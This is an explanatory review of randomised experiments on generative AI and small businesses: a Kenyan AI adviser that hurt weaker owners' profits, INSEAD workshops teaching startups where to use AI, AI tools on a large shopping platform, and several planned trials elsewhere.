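To look for subtler differences, Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to guess from an owner's messages which half the owner belonged to. It was right 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. A model trained on the adviser's replies was right 48 percent of the time. These tests showed no sign that weaker owners asked worse questions or received worse advice, though they would have missed a small difference.

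Weaker owners did not ignore the adviser's replies either. The surveys asked owners to describe recent changes to their products, services and strategies. A word was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in an owner's description if it had appeared in the adviser's replies to that owner, even after the researchers controlled for the words in the owner's own questions. This was true of both the weaker and stronger halves of owners.

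Weaker and stronger owners made different changes. Among weaker owners without the adviser, 41 percent described discounts, special offers or advertising. The adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points but had no clear effect on the share among stronger owners. Stronger owners with the adviser used about 20 percent more rare words, such as "detergent", "headphones" and "rabbit", which suggests changes specific to their business. About 11 percent of them mentioned the AI without prompting, compared with 2 to 3 percent of weaker owners who had it.

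The owners' own descriptions illustrate this contrast. One stronger owner began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe on the AI's advice. Another, who owned a car wash, tried a new detergent and added a cybercafe and a place to buy soft drinks. A third got advice on keeping the power on during blackouts, and a poultry farmer who bought chicks the AI recommended could sell a chick for 250 to 300 shillings instead of 150. Weaker owners with the adviser described cutting prices, offering a discount on purchases above 1,000 shillings, and painting the shop to advertise it.

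A discount can easily cost more than it brings in. Suppose a shop buys phone chargers for 800 shillings, sells them for 1,000 and sells 50 a month, for a profit of 10,000 shillings. A 10 percent discount halves the profit on each charger, so the shop has to sell 100 a month to make the same profit. Advertising can also lose money, because the owner pays for it whether or not customers come.

Two complete conversations in the appendix show how much the adviser left to the owner. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The adviser's suggestions included bulk discounts, a free litre with every ten and occasional "buy one get one free" offers, although the seller's costs had just gone up. The seller then asked what else to stock, and chose other dairy products from the adviser's list. Cheese and yoghurt did badly, and the seller couldn't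 find a reliable supplier. When the seller reported that yoghurt hadn't worked, the adviser gave a new list of ideas that began with making cheese, although cheese had also done badly.

The owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, who was in the stronger half, got similar suggestions but questioned them. The owner wrote that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for them. The owner also doubted the advice to collect feedback, since many customers were passengers who might never return. After a new special meal sold fairly well, the owner asked whether to replace the whole menu, and the adviser recommended trying one dish at a time. The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, and the conversations don't show what happened to either owner's profits. But they fit the model of advice in which owners with the same suggestions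 get different results because they choose differently.

One step in this explanation is weak. Among stronger owners without the adviser, 55 percent described discounts or advertising, slightly more than among weaker owners with it, so these tactics can't be bad for every business. The car-wash owner gave customers special offers too, and another stronger owner introduced discounts for buying in bulk. The measure is also rough, because it counts any description that contains words such as "free", "offer" or "reduce", including free delivery and "offering after sales service".

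The most likely explanation is that weaker owners cut prices or advertised when it didn't pay. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the researchers randomised who had access to the adviser, not which suggestions owners followed.

### An earlier explanation that the researchers dropped

In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues explained the same results differently. They thought weaker owners did worse because these owners had asked for help with harder problems, which no adviser could solve. One wrote that low demand was bankrupting a shoe shop. An owner with an easier question had 20,000 shillings to spend on expansion and asked what to consider first.

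The researchers measured difficulty by comparing the meaning of each question with two benchmark questions, one from a business in serious trouble and one from a business with few problems. Weaker owners' questions were 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled business's question, but the confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 0.47, and the p-value was 0.10. Some other versions of the test gave stronger results, but the evidence was suggestive at best.

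The revised draft, later in 2024, replaced this account with the one about choosing and carrying out advice, which the published version kept. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, told readers of the first draft that the interpretation had "evolved significantly". Versions of the old explanation still circulate, though the published study does not support them. An online assessment from March 2026, *R0007/2026-03-20/C014* (2026), attributes the split to weaker owners seeking help with complex problems beyond the AI's abilities. A summary by ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, attributes it to a mismatch between the advice that weaker owners needed and the advice they got.

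The estimates changed less. The gap between the halves was 0.27 standard deviations in both 2024 drafts, "nearly 0.25" in a later preprint of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and over 0.20 in the journal version. The researchers also became more cautious about the stronger owners, writing that they "benefited" in the first draft and "may have benefited" in the last.

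If hard questions were the problem, weaker owners could use AI safely for easier tasks, such as planning an expansion. But if the problem is choosing among the AI's suggestions, they could lose money even on ordinary questions about pricing. The change in explanation is also a reason to treat the current one as tentative, since the researchers found both by searching the same conversations for patterns after they had seen the results.

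### How well the result holds up

In a public plan on 21 August 2023, the researchers committed to three ways of dividing the sample: by earlier performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. They did this about two weeks before the typical owner answered the first follow-up survey, which reduced the risk of trying many divisions until one showed a difference by luck. Only earlier performance made a detectable difference, and it still did after a correction for testing all three.

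The plan also listed four ways of calculating the index. Two used a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to proportional changes, and their results were weaker. Otis and colleagues prefer the figures in plain shillings because the other scale turns a month of zero sales into an extreme score, more than five standard deviations below the average. That objection is sound, but the evidence is still stronger for a wider gap in shillings than for a gap that grew in proportion to what owners already earned.

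Earlier performance also only roughly predicts who gains. In the revised draft, Otis and colleagues used machine learning to sort owners by how much the adviser was likely to help them. The half predicted to benefit more gained 0.35 standard deviations on average, and the other half lost 0.27. The share of stronger owners was 34 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second, which implies that roughly a third of the first group had started out in the weaker half of the sample.

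Low profits can result from a bad location, a lack of cash or a business being only a few months old, as well as from poor judgement, and any of these circumstances might also make advice harder to use. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* notes that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. This may be especially true of the weakest firms. The study didn't measure judgement separately, so its results can't distinguish owners who chose badly from those who chose reasonably but couldn't afford to carry out the idea.

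The owners reported all the revenue and profit figures themselves. If those with the adviser had wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have reported better results, which could inflate the stronger owners' gain but would not explain the weaker owners' loss. The adviser may also have taught some owners to count their costs properly, so that they reported lower profits without earning less. But the surveys found no clear change in record-keeping and other management practices, which makes this less likely.

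The follow-up lasted about two months. A discount or an advertisement costs money immediately, but the customers it attracts may bring in profit for a year. Weaker owners might also learn from a few failures which suggestions to distrust, or they might run out of money first. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a short-term loss, but it provides little evidence about how these businesses were doing a year later.

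Published accounts conflict on how much experience the 640 owners had with AI. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states that 80 percent had never used ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool. But the appendix to the published study reports that 36 percent were using ChatGPT at least once a week before the experiment began. If the appendix is correct, inexperience is a weaker explanation for the losses, especially since weekly ChatGPT users did not get clearly different results from the others. Many owners in the control group would also have been getting some AI advice already, so the experiment would have measured the effect of adding a tailored adviser with reminders to whatever people already used.

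### What a better adviser could change

A model from late 2026 would give the same owners better advice than GPT-4 did, so those who followed it uncritically would probably lose less. It could prompt the milk seller for the new cost per litre and calculate how many extra litres the seller would have to sell to make up for a discount. It could also keep track of what the seller had already tried.

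The adviser's design may matter as much as the model. Klinger, who works on AI mentors for small firms, compares the Kenyan adviser to "a brainstorming engine", because it produced a list of ideas and left the owner to pick. This suits an owner who can already tell which ideas fit. An adviser could instead recommend one option, explain what would have to be true for it to be profitable, and suggest a cheap test before the owner spends much. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers propose giving the adviser an owner's financial data, adding warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and passing important decisions to a person. Later trials with other small businesses have tested some other designs.

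Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from something that would probably help the great majority of owners. He and Otis disclosed that they were paid contractors at OpenAI when the study was published. Holtz is optimistic partly because the adviser cost only a few dollars per owner, while training programmes with human teachers usually cost hundreds and raise performance by about 10 to 15 percent. But few studies of those programmes report results separately for weaker and stronger businesses, so human advice may have the same uneven effects unnoticed.

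A chatbot can't provide some of what these owners lacked. The milk seller needed a reliable supplier and customers who wanted yoghurt. Better questions would help the seller see what to find out, but somebody would still have to visit suppliers and offer people samples. A chatbot also can't lend the money that many of its suggestions require.

Wider use could change the results as well. The 322 owners with the adviser were spread across a country of more than 50 million people, so few of them probably competed with one another. If every food stall at a minibus terminus had an adviser that recommended discounts, the owners could all end up cutting prices.

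## A field experiment that taught startups where to use AI

The Kenyan experiment gave an AI adviser to some business owners and not to others. In autumn 2025, Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning instead tested the effect of knowing where to use AI. All 515 startups in their experiment had the same AI tools and technical training, but only about half studied how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The resulting working paper, *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), reports that this half found 44 percent more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest.

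### The startups and the workshops

The startups were in the AI Founder Sprint, a three-month online accelerator at the business school INSEAD. *CONVOCATORIA* (2025), a repost of INSEAD's call for applicants, describes a programme that charges no fee, takes no equity and is for founders of "AI-first" startups. Founders who doubted that AI was useful had little reason to apply.

The typical startup had four people. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's summary of the paper, reports that 52.6 percent had launched a product and 55.3 percent had customers at the start. About a third had revenue, and about a third had raised outside money. Most were much younger and smaller than those in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

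The researchers sorted the startups by continent, by progress (whether they had revenue, investment and a launched product) and by whether they already used AI in at least three ways. A computer then randomly assigned the startups in each category to one of two groups. The final sample had 255 startups in the group that studied AI cases and 260 in the comparison group.

Every startup received about $25,000 worth of credits and software from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud. Founders in both groups attended a weekly three-hour technical class, where they learned to build prototypes quickly, set up agents and "vibe-code" (describe software in ordinary language and let an AI write it). Both groups could pitch to investors and compete for $100,000 in funding.

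By design, the two groups of founders learned different things at a separate one-hour workshop each week. The comparison group studied standard startup methods, such as describing the ideal customer and testing an idea before building it. The other group studied firms that had reorganised their work around AI, with diagrams of how the work flowed before and after. This group could also attend classes with the founders of such firms.

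One case was FazeShift, a startup that automates accounts receivable, the work of collecting what customers owe. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes the usual process as eight steps that alternate between software and a clerk. The clerk copies figures from a spreadsheet into an accounting program, checks the bank's website for the payment and writes an email to the customer. A chatbot could speed up the email, but the clerk would still do the copying and checking. FazeShift instead has AI do every step and pass only the unusual cases to a person.

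In a made-up example, an invoice takes the clerk 20 minutes, including 4 to write the email. An AI that halves the writing time saves 2 minutes. If the AI handles the whole sequence and one invoice in ten still needs 20 minutes of a person's time, each invoice takes 2 minutes of human work on average. The case was meant to teach founders to look for a chain of steps that AI could take over, instead of speeding up the first task that came to mind.

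Other cases applied the same idea to building products. At Ryz Labs, a founder gives one product description to several AI coding tools, which build different versions at the same time. The founder tests the best version on a call with a user, has AI rebuild it during the call and tests it again. Gamma, which makes presentation software, uses AI to spot patterns in how people use the product and to produce new variants, so one product manager can do what used to take a team. Somebody now has to design tests to check that the variants are improvements.

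### The mapping problem

Kim, Kim and Koning use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm's work. An LLM can help with so many tasks that a founder can't try them all. Founders tend to begin with familiar jobs, such as drafting emails or answering customers, and may never get to the one that holds the business back. The best use may also require changing several tasks together. A startup with 40 regular tasks has 780 possible pairs and many more combinations of three or more. FazeShift's process, for example, involves eight steps.

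The experiment separates this problem from access and technical skill. The researchers randomly assigned startups to two groups, and both had the same credits, models and technical classes. A later difference in performance is therefore more likely to come from what founders learned in the workshops.

Besides providing information, the workshops explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across the firm and build it into their products, according to the experiment's public registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025). Some founders may already have known about these uses and only needed a push. The comparison group spent that hour on ordinary startup lessons, so the results show how much more useful the AI cases were than those lessons. The effect compared with no workshop could be larger or smaller.

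The experiment tested the effect of teaching startups where to use AI, not the effect of AI itself. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from it in *Import AI 452* that "AI firms will out-compete non-AI firms". That may be right, but the experiment had no non-AI firms. The startups in the comparison group found an average of 6.1 uses for AI during the programme. If AI had already doubled productivity in both groups, comparing them would not reveal that gain.

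### What changed

The table shows the main results. Figures marked "about" follow from the published differences and percentages.

| Outcome | Comparison group | Group that studied AI cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 6.1 | 8.8 | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | about 19 | about 21 | 12% more |
| Startups that won paying customers | about 61% | about 72% | 11 points, or 18% more |
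| Revenue (comparison group = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | about $560,000 | about $340,000 | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | – | – | no change |

These estimates are imprecise. For paying customers, a simple calculation from the size of the two groups gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19 percentage points, so the workshops probably helped, but the benefit could be small. Startups that studied the AI cases were 4.7 percentage points more likely to launch a product, but in an experiment of this size that difference could easily be due to chance. The fall in capital sought has a p-value below 0.05.

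Kim and colleagues registered three main outcomes: the number of uses for AI, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. The index combined whether a startup had a launched product, customers, revenue and investment. The amount of revenue, which gave the most striking result, was a secondary outcome, as was demand for capital and labour. The researchers had therefore planned to measure all the headline results.

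The extra uses for AI were mostly in product development, strategy and business operations. Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages, which suggests that founders find those uses without help. The categories are rough, however. The researchers had an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort the uses. *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post by thinkingaides, objects that "Product and Strategy Design" mixes AI features in a startup's product, such as a chatbot, with AI that the founders use to plan.

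Founders who had studied the AI cases also completed about 2.2 more internal tasks, such as building the product, designing a web page or making a financial projection, but they did not complete more external tasks, such as interviewing customers or pitching to investors. Clark quotes a founder who made in a few hours what an outside development team had previously charged $1,000 to make.

More of these startups won customers even though their founders did no more selling. They may have had better products to show, or been able to deliver work they would otherwise have turned down. One startup in the experiment built an AI system that sorted work, checked that it complied with the rules and priced bids. The startup went from no revenue to $40,000 and four paying customers in ten weeks, without hiring technical staff, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital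 Data Design Institute at Harvard.

The researchers also estimated that each additional use for AI led to 0.85 more completed tasks and about 26 percent more revenue. This mostly restates the main result per use, since multiplying revenue by 1.26 for each of the 2.7 extra uses raises it to about 1.9 times its original level. The per-use estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. If founders also chose better uses or learned other things about running a startup, a founder who simply adds one more use for AI shouldn't expect 26 percent more revenue.

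### Less money sought, but no fewer workers

These businesses may have sought less capital because AI had made them cheaper to grow. A founder who can build the next version without paying a development team needs to raise less and can keep a larger share of the company. This explanation would fit the theory of cheaper experiments.

But the figure is the amount founders expected to need, which can differ from what they later raise or spend. One of the AI cases, on Ranger, also taught founders to put off raising money. Ranger began by testing other companies' software by hand, learned which steps were routine, and then automated them. Customers paid from the first day, so its founder could leave raising capital until the end. A founder who had just studied Ranger might name a smaller sum because of that lesson, even if their own startup's costs had not changed.

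Kim and colleagues also found that gains in the investment startups actually obtained, like gains in revenue, were largest among the most successful startups. This is compatible with the 39.5 percent figure, since a startup that has just raised money may ask for less. But it makes that figure poor evidence that investors will put less money into startups that use AI well.

The measure of labour demand has a similar weakness, because it counts the roles founders said they hoped to fill. Ten weeks is also a short time for a four-person company to change its hiring plans. So this result doesn't conflict with the finding in *AI-Native Firms* that startups built around AI are 25 percent smaller than similar startups.

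### Who ended up ahead, and who started there

The gains in revenue were much larger at the 90th percentile and above than lower down. The researchers measured these gains by comparing startups at the same position in the two groups' revenue rankings, such as the startup in each group that earned more than 90 percent of the others.

Buteau takes this to mean that the AI cases were a "force multiplier for the most promising ventures". That would fit if the startups ranked highest by final revenue had also looked the most promising at the start, but the ranking can't show whether they did.

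In an invented example, each group has 100 startups. In the comparison group, 90 startups earn $1,000 each and ten earn $20,000 each. In the group taught where to use AI, 90 also earn $1,000 each, but the top ten earn $46,000 each. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high in the taught group ($5,500 instead of $2,900), and the top tenth accounts for the entire gain.

Final revenues alone can't show whether the workshops favoured startups that were already ahead, because that depends on where each startup began. If all ten of the top startups already had customers, the workshops helped those that were ahead. If five had customers and five didn't, the workshops made the results more unequal without favouring either group.

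Kim and colleagues found no larger gains among startups that had made more progress before the programme, or among founders with technical backgrounds. The one clear difference favoured startups that had no customers at the start, for which the effect on winning customers was 19.6 percentage points larger than for the rest (p < 0.05). Given the average effect of 11 points, this implies a gain of roughly 22 points for those startups and 2 points for the others. Part of this difference is automatic, because a startup that already has customers can't win its first one again.

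The researchers argue that if general management skill were the obstacle, stronger startups should have gained more. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. Revenue, investment and a launched product are weak measures of a founder's skill when the company may be only a few months old. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of a sample also takes about four times as many startups as detecting an average effect of the same size, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for skilled founders. Those who reached the top may have had better judgement from the start that these milestones didn't capture.

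Even so, the pattern differs from the one in Kenya, where owners with lower earlier profits did worse with AI advice. The startups that began behind in the INSEAD programme had passed a selection process, and their founders received weeks of technical training. The founders also studied what particular firms had done, while the Kenyan owners had to choose from lists of suggestions. Any of these differences, or the better models of 2025, could explain why the startups that began behind did not lose out.

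### The limits of ten weeks of founders' reports

The revenue result is the most impressive and probably the most fragile. A ratio of 1.9 can mean a rise from only $1,000 to $1,900, and one contract can greatly increase a four-person startup's revenue. In the invented example, a $260,000 contract for one startup in the comparison group would erase the difference between the averages. In the registration, the researchers planned to cap extreme financial figures, which would limit any one startup's influence. But only about 25 of the 255 startups that studied the AI cases were above their group's 90th percentile, so the evidence about large successes comes from few companies.

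Another doubt comes from a chart in the paper, highlighted in the blog post by thinkingaides, in which 48.1 percent of the comparison group and 46.6 percent of the group that received the AI cases had any revenue. Only about a third of the startups had revenue at the start, so the chart probably describes a later date. If it does, the AI cases didn't help more startups earn their first revenue, and the whole gain came from larger amounts at startups that had some. This would fit the concentration of gains at the top. It is harder to reconcile with the 11-point rise in startups that won paying customers, unless some of those customers had not yet paid.

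The founders reported all of this themselves in weekly surveys. Two people independently checked every reported use of AI and flagged duplicates, and a third settled disagreements, so founders couldn't raise their count by describing the same use twice. But founders who had spent weeks studying AI cases may have been quicker to notice and mention their own uses. At least one use that counted, drafting answers for an accelerator application, had little to do with how the business made its product. Tasks, customers and revenue are less open to this problem, though founders in both groups were competing for funding, so they had a reason to present these favourably.

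Dropouts seem to be a smaller concern. The researchers had enrolled 585 startups when they registered the experiment, but analysed 515. The two final groups are almost equal in size, which suggests that similar numbers left each, though the kinds of startup that left could still differ. Only 1.6 percent of the 515 dropped out later. Founders in the two groups could also have shared what they learned. The researchers checked attendance against video-call records to keep the workshops separate, and any sharing that still happened would have made the measured effect too small.

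Ten weeks is long enough to build a product and find a first customer, but too short to show whether the gains last. The startups might keep finding better ways to use AI, or they might have made the most valuable changes during the programme and then grown at the same rate as the others. Mistakes can also take longer than ten weeks to surface. The blog post mentions a startup that used an AI agent to plan clinical trials, apparently without an expert to check the plans. Such a startup could complete more tasks immediately and only later discover that it had misunderstood the regulator's rules. The experiment counted tasks but didn't measure their quality.

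The experiment also cannot show which part of the workshops worked. Founders studied several cases, were encouraged to use AI widely, and could hear from people who had built their companies around it. Most of the effect might come from FazeShift's lesson about chains of tasks or from the encouragement, so an accelerator that wanted the same result would have to copy the workshops in full.

The result is also hard to apply to other kinds of business. Nordqvist (2026) warns in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology* against using it to forecast what established firms would gain. Four people who work mainly with software can change how they work in a weekend, but a large company can't. A salon owner could also change her work quickly, but she has fewer chains of computer tasks to hand over to AI, and the cases probably wouldn't help her without the technical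 training that both groups received.

The experiment suggests that founders of startups like these can learn to use AI better in a few hours, without first becoming programmers. That makes the skill easier to spread than talent or money, but competitors can learn it just as easily.

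## Experiments with online sellers and other small businesses

An online marketplace can use AI to do jobs such as answering shoppers' questions or writing product descriptions without asking its sellers to do anything, whereas an owner who gets advice from an AI still has to decide what to do with it. In *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed seven experiments with this use of AI at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. Hundreds of thousands of sellers, most of them small businesses, use the platform to reach buyers in more than 100 countries.

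### Seven tasks on a shopping platform

Between September 2023 and June 2024, the platform added generative AI to seven tasks. In six of the experiments, it randomly assigned shoppers to either the AI version or the usual one. In the experiment on Google advertisements, it assigned products instead. Prices were the same for both groups, so AI is the likely cause of any clear difference in spending.

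| Task | Usual version | AI version | Sample | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before buying | Automatic message that no service was available | Chatbot | 44,614 shoppers | +16.3% |
| Search | Literal translation of the query | Translation that interprets what the shopper wants | 1.8 million shoppers | +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Existing text, if any | AI text above the existing text | 4.8 million shoppers | +2.1% |
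| Phone notifications | About 2,000 messages written by staff | About 2.7 million AI messages, sent to some of the group | 13.7 million shoppers | +1.6% (not significant) |
| Google advertisement titles | Seller's own title | AI rewrite of that title | 1.2 million products | −4.5% (not significant) |

The other two experiments have no sales data. In one, AI helped sellers contest chargebacks, which are payments that a bank reverses at the buyer's request, and raised the success rate by 15 percent. In the other, AI translated between support staff in the Philippines and shoppers who didn't speak English, and raised satisfaction by 5.2 percent. The platform's analysts produced both figures, and Fang and colleagues couldn't check them.

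Compared with offering no help, the chatbot raised average spending over two months from about $1.69 to $1.96 per shopper. In a further comparison with human agents, sales were 3.7 percent higher with the chatbot, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Sales were highest when the chatbot passed unresolved questions to a person. They were 11.5 percent higher than with human agents alone, though this estimate is also uncertain (p < 0.1).

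Product descriptions followed a similar pattern. Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no description. In the English-language part of the experiment, sales of products with descriptions under 50 words rose by 6.5 percent, while sales of those with longer descriptions barely changed. AI therefore seems to have helped most where the existing work was missing or inadequate.

The chatbot and product description experiments covered only products that the platform itself sold, so neither measured what small sellers would gain. Very small sellers might benefit from such tools, since a one-person shop can't answer questions around the clock or in languages its owner doesn't speak.

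In the tasks with clear gains, more shoppers bought something, but those who bought didn't spend significantly more. Returns didn't rise significantly either, and they fell by 3.9 percent with the AI descriptions, which suggests that the new text didn't mislead many people. Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the tasks together would add $4.63 to $5.18 in sales per shopper per year. They leave out the advertisement titles, assume that the short-term gains last, and don't subtract the cost of building and running the AI.

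### Why two tasks showed no clear gain in sales

The notifications probably helped. The share of shoppers who bought something rose by 3 percent, which is statistically significant. A few large orders could swing total sales, because only about 0.16 percent of shoppers bought anything on the day Fang and colleagues analysed. The platform also cautiously sent AI messages to only about 40 percent of the group that was supposed to get them, which would have diluted any effect.

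The AI advertisement titles look more like a real failure, because products with them got 7.7 percent fewer views and 10.3 percent fewer clicks, and both drops are too large to be due to chance. The platform hadn't trained the model on e-commerce advertising, and the model removed words that sellers use to attract attention. For example, it changed the start of a title for cycling sunglasses from "2024 New Arrival" to "Men's Polarized". Fang and colleagues also suggest that Google's system may have ranked the AI titles lower, but they couldn't test this.

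### Small and new sellers compared with established ones

Fang and colleagues reported in an October 2025 draft that smaller and newer sellers gained disproportionately. In a later version, they found "limited statistical evidence" of any difference. Only three of the experiments (search, notifications and advertisement titles) allow the comparison. In each, the researchers divided sellers separately by annual sales, years on the platform, and the number of sub-accounts for the store, a rough sign of how many people work there.

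The search experiment gives the strongest evidence that small sellers gained more:

| How the researchers divided sellers | Smaller or newer sellers | Larger or older sellers | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | +3.7% | +2.2% | 0.57 |
| Under five years on the platform, or longer | +5.4% | +0.6% | 0.07 |
| Fewer than three sub-accounts, or more | +5.2% | +0.2% | 0.05 |

The notification and advertisement experiments show no significant gap in sales on any of the three measures. Across all three experiments, two of the nine comparisons have a p-value below 0.1, and about one would be expected by chance, so the search result is only suggestive. It is also limited to shoppers who used Arabic, Japanese or Polish, languages that the platform's old translation had handled poorly.

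If small sellers did gain more from better search, it may be because of what they sell. In the search experiment, sales of less popular products rose by 4.9 percent, while sales of the most popular ones didn't rise (p = 0.03 for the difference). When a search system interprets a query accurately, a shopper can find an unusual item instead of the bestseller in its category. New and small sellers probably stock more of these unusual items, though Fang and colleagues didn't test this.

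AI also helped inexperienced buyers more than experienced ones, and the evidence for this is better. In the search experiment, shoppers who had bought little in the previous month spent 7.5 percent more with AI, while the others spent about the same with or without it. The description and notification experiments show the same pattern.

### Advising an owner and doing the work

The small-business owners in Kenya had to choose among an AI adviser's suggestions, and the weaker half did worse. Otis and colleagues point out in an early draft that an owner can't copy and paste business advice the way an office worker can paste in a paragraph. Someone has to pick an idea, adapt it and carry it out. On the shopping platform, engineers picked the task and the AI carried it out, so a seller with poor judgement could not choose badly.

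A platform can also find out whether its choice was right. It needed 4.8 million shoppers to detect the 2.1 percent gain from product descriptions, because most shoppers buy nothing and a few spend a lot. Suppose a small online shop with equally variable customers shows an AI description to 500 visitors and the old one to another 500. Sales in one group would often be more than 50 percent higher or lower than in the other by luck alone, so the owner couldn't tell whether the AI description works. Someone with a car wash has even fewer customers.

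The seller results are compatible with this explanation but give it little support. Small sellers as a group didn't lose from the search tool. A simple calculation from the published standard errors puts the effect on sellers with low annual sales at a gain of between about 0.5 and 7 percent. The same calculation gives a range from a 7 percent loss to a 9 percent gain for notifications, and from a 15 percent loss to a 7 percent gain for advertisement titles, so either could have harmed these sellers. Size is also a poor measure of judgement, since a new seller may be very capable. To settle the question, an experiment would have to give some sellers a tool that did the work and others a tool that only advised them, and none did.

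Several other differences could explain the contrast with Kenya:

- **Prices.** The platform held prices fixed, while the Kenyan adviser was free to suggest discounts, which may be what hurt the weaker owners.
- **Outcome.** Fang and colleagues measured sales. The Kenyan study also measured profit, which can fall when sales rise.
- **Model.** Both studies used models from about the same period, but the platform's engineers could adapt theirs to a narrow job. The Kenyan adviser had to handle everything from yoghurt to power cuts.
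- **Who pays for a mistake.** A Kenyan owner paid for a failed promotion personally. The platform could spread a failure over about 620,000 products and then drop the idea.

Sellers can still be harmed when a platform decides for them. Products with the AI-generated advertisement titles, which the sellers hadn't chosen, lost about a tenth of their clicks.

Evidence from customer service also suggests that having to choose which AI advice to follow isn't always a problem. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, an AI assistant suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it, and service agents could use, change or ignore each suggestion. Service became faster and customer ratings rose, though some of the best agents seem to have done worse with the assistant. The problems were narrow and familiar, as in the earlier study of support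 agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Weaker performers may therefore lose from AI advice mainly when the question is very open, such as how to make a shop more profitable.

### Trials of AI advice and training

Researchers still know little about how generative AI affects small and medium-sized firms, according to *AI and the Economy*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. Several randomised trials should add to the evidence, but those described here have no published results yet.

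*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes the trial most similar to the Kenyan experiment. Half of its 332 small-business owners in Kampala have an AI mentor that helps them understand their customers and increase demand. The trial measures sales and profits, so it could show whether an AI adviser from 2025 or 2026 does better than one from 2023. But with 166 owners in each group, it would probably miss an average effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, unless repeated surveys remove much of the noise. A difference in effect between weaker and stronger owners would be even harder to detect.

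Other trials test training. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a trial in Chile that planned to offer a short online course to half of about 900 owners of very small firms and to measure revenue and profits after about two and six months. The course uses AI prompts to teach marketing, stock control, record-keeping and financial planning. The trial could show whether a cheap course pays off for ordinary owners, as INSEAD's workshops seem to have done for startups. But it can't separate the value of AI from the value of learning to keep accounts, because the other owners get no course until the trial ends.

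A British trial tries to separate the effect of training from the effects of AI tools and personal help. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a plan for 300 to 400 small and medium-sized firms to attend the same half-day workshop. Some would then get a year's free access to paid AI tools, and others would get the tools plus nine months of free consulting. The trial is relevant to a suggestion by Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, who told Columbia Business School that human coaches may help people who lack the expertise to use AI advice well. But each group that gets extra help would have only about 50 firms, so the trial could detect only large differences in revenue.

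The Tanzanian trial reaches people who may not have a smartphone. Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana (2026), in *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, randomly divided 3,000 current and aspiring business owners into four groups. One group can phone an AI assistant and ask it questions in Swahili, another gets recorded lessons about credit, a third gets both, and the last gets neither. The researchers aim to interview 1,200 participants about borrowing, financial knowledge and confidence, which could show whether answers on demand help more than a fixed course. They treat income as an exploratory outcome, so the trial is unlikely to settle whether the assistant raises incomes. Results are due in 2027, according to *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI to Enhance Financial Literacy*, a page from IPA, a research organisation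 helping to run the trial.

J-PAL's *AI Saathi* outlines a pilot in Pakistan with 200 clients of a rural development organisation, using an assistant designed for women who can't read. The pilot compares groups that receive business advice, emotional support, both or neither. With 50 people in each group, it is mainly preparation for a larger trial.

Such trials can be hard to run. The UK government's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* reports that officials first planned a randomised trial of the fund, which helps small firms pay for AI training, but judged this unfeasible.

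Some projects already use different designs, though no trial has yet shown that these raise profits. Klinger, who criticised the Kenyan adviser for leaving owners with a list of ideas, leads MAIA, a project that coaches small businesses in Peru, Panama and Colombia over WhatsApp. According to MAIA's *AI business coaching*, the coach chooses one step a week for each business, supplies something ready to use, such as a sign or a price calculation, and asks within 24 hours how it went. The coach therefore does some of the work as well as giving advice.

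An outside evaluation surveyed 102 Colombian coffee farmers before and after they used MAIA. The share with a formally registered business rose from 2 to 17 percent, and 55 percent reported making changes the coach recommended. The evaluation had no comparison group, so some of the farmers might have registered anyway. In the website's sample conversation, the coach suggests selling two menus for the price of one on slow afternoons. That may suit a restaurant with empty tables and cheap ingredients, but similar promotions may have cost weaker owners money in Kenya.

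### What people ask when they can ask anything

*What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (GiveDirectly, 2026) describes a pilot in rural Rwanda that gives some idea of what people want from a chatbot. The charity offered the chatbot to 832 people who were also receiving about $1,000 each in cash. Between November 2025 and April 2026 they sent it about 21,000 messages, roughly 25 each. GiveDirectly collected no detailed economic data, so the pilot can't show whether the answers helped anyone's business.

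People asked how to spend the money, what goods were selling for and how to run a business. They also asked about marriage problems and why a child coughed at night. Use rose late in the evening, after farm work, when no adviser or training course would have been available.

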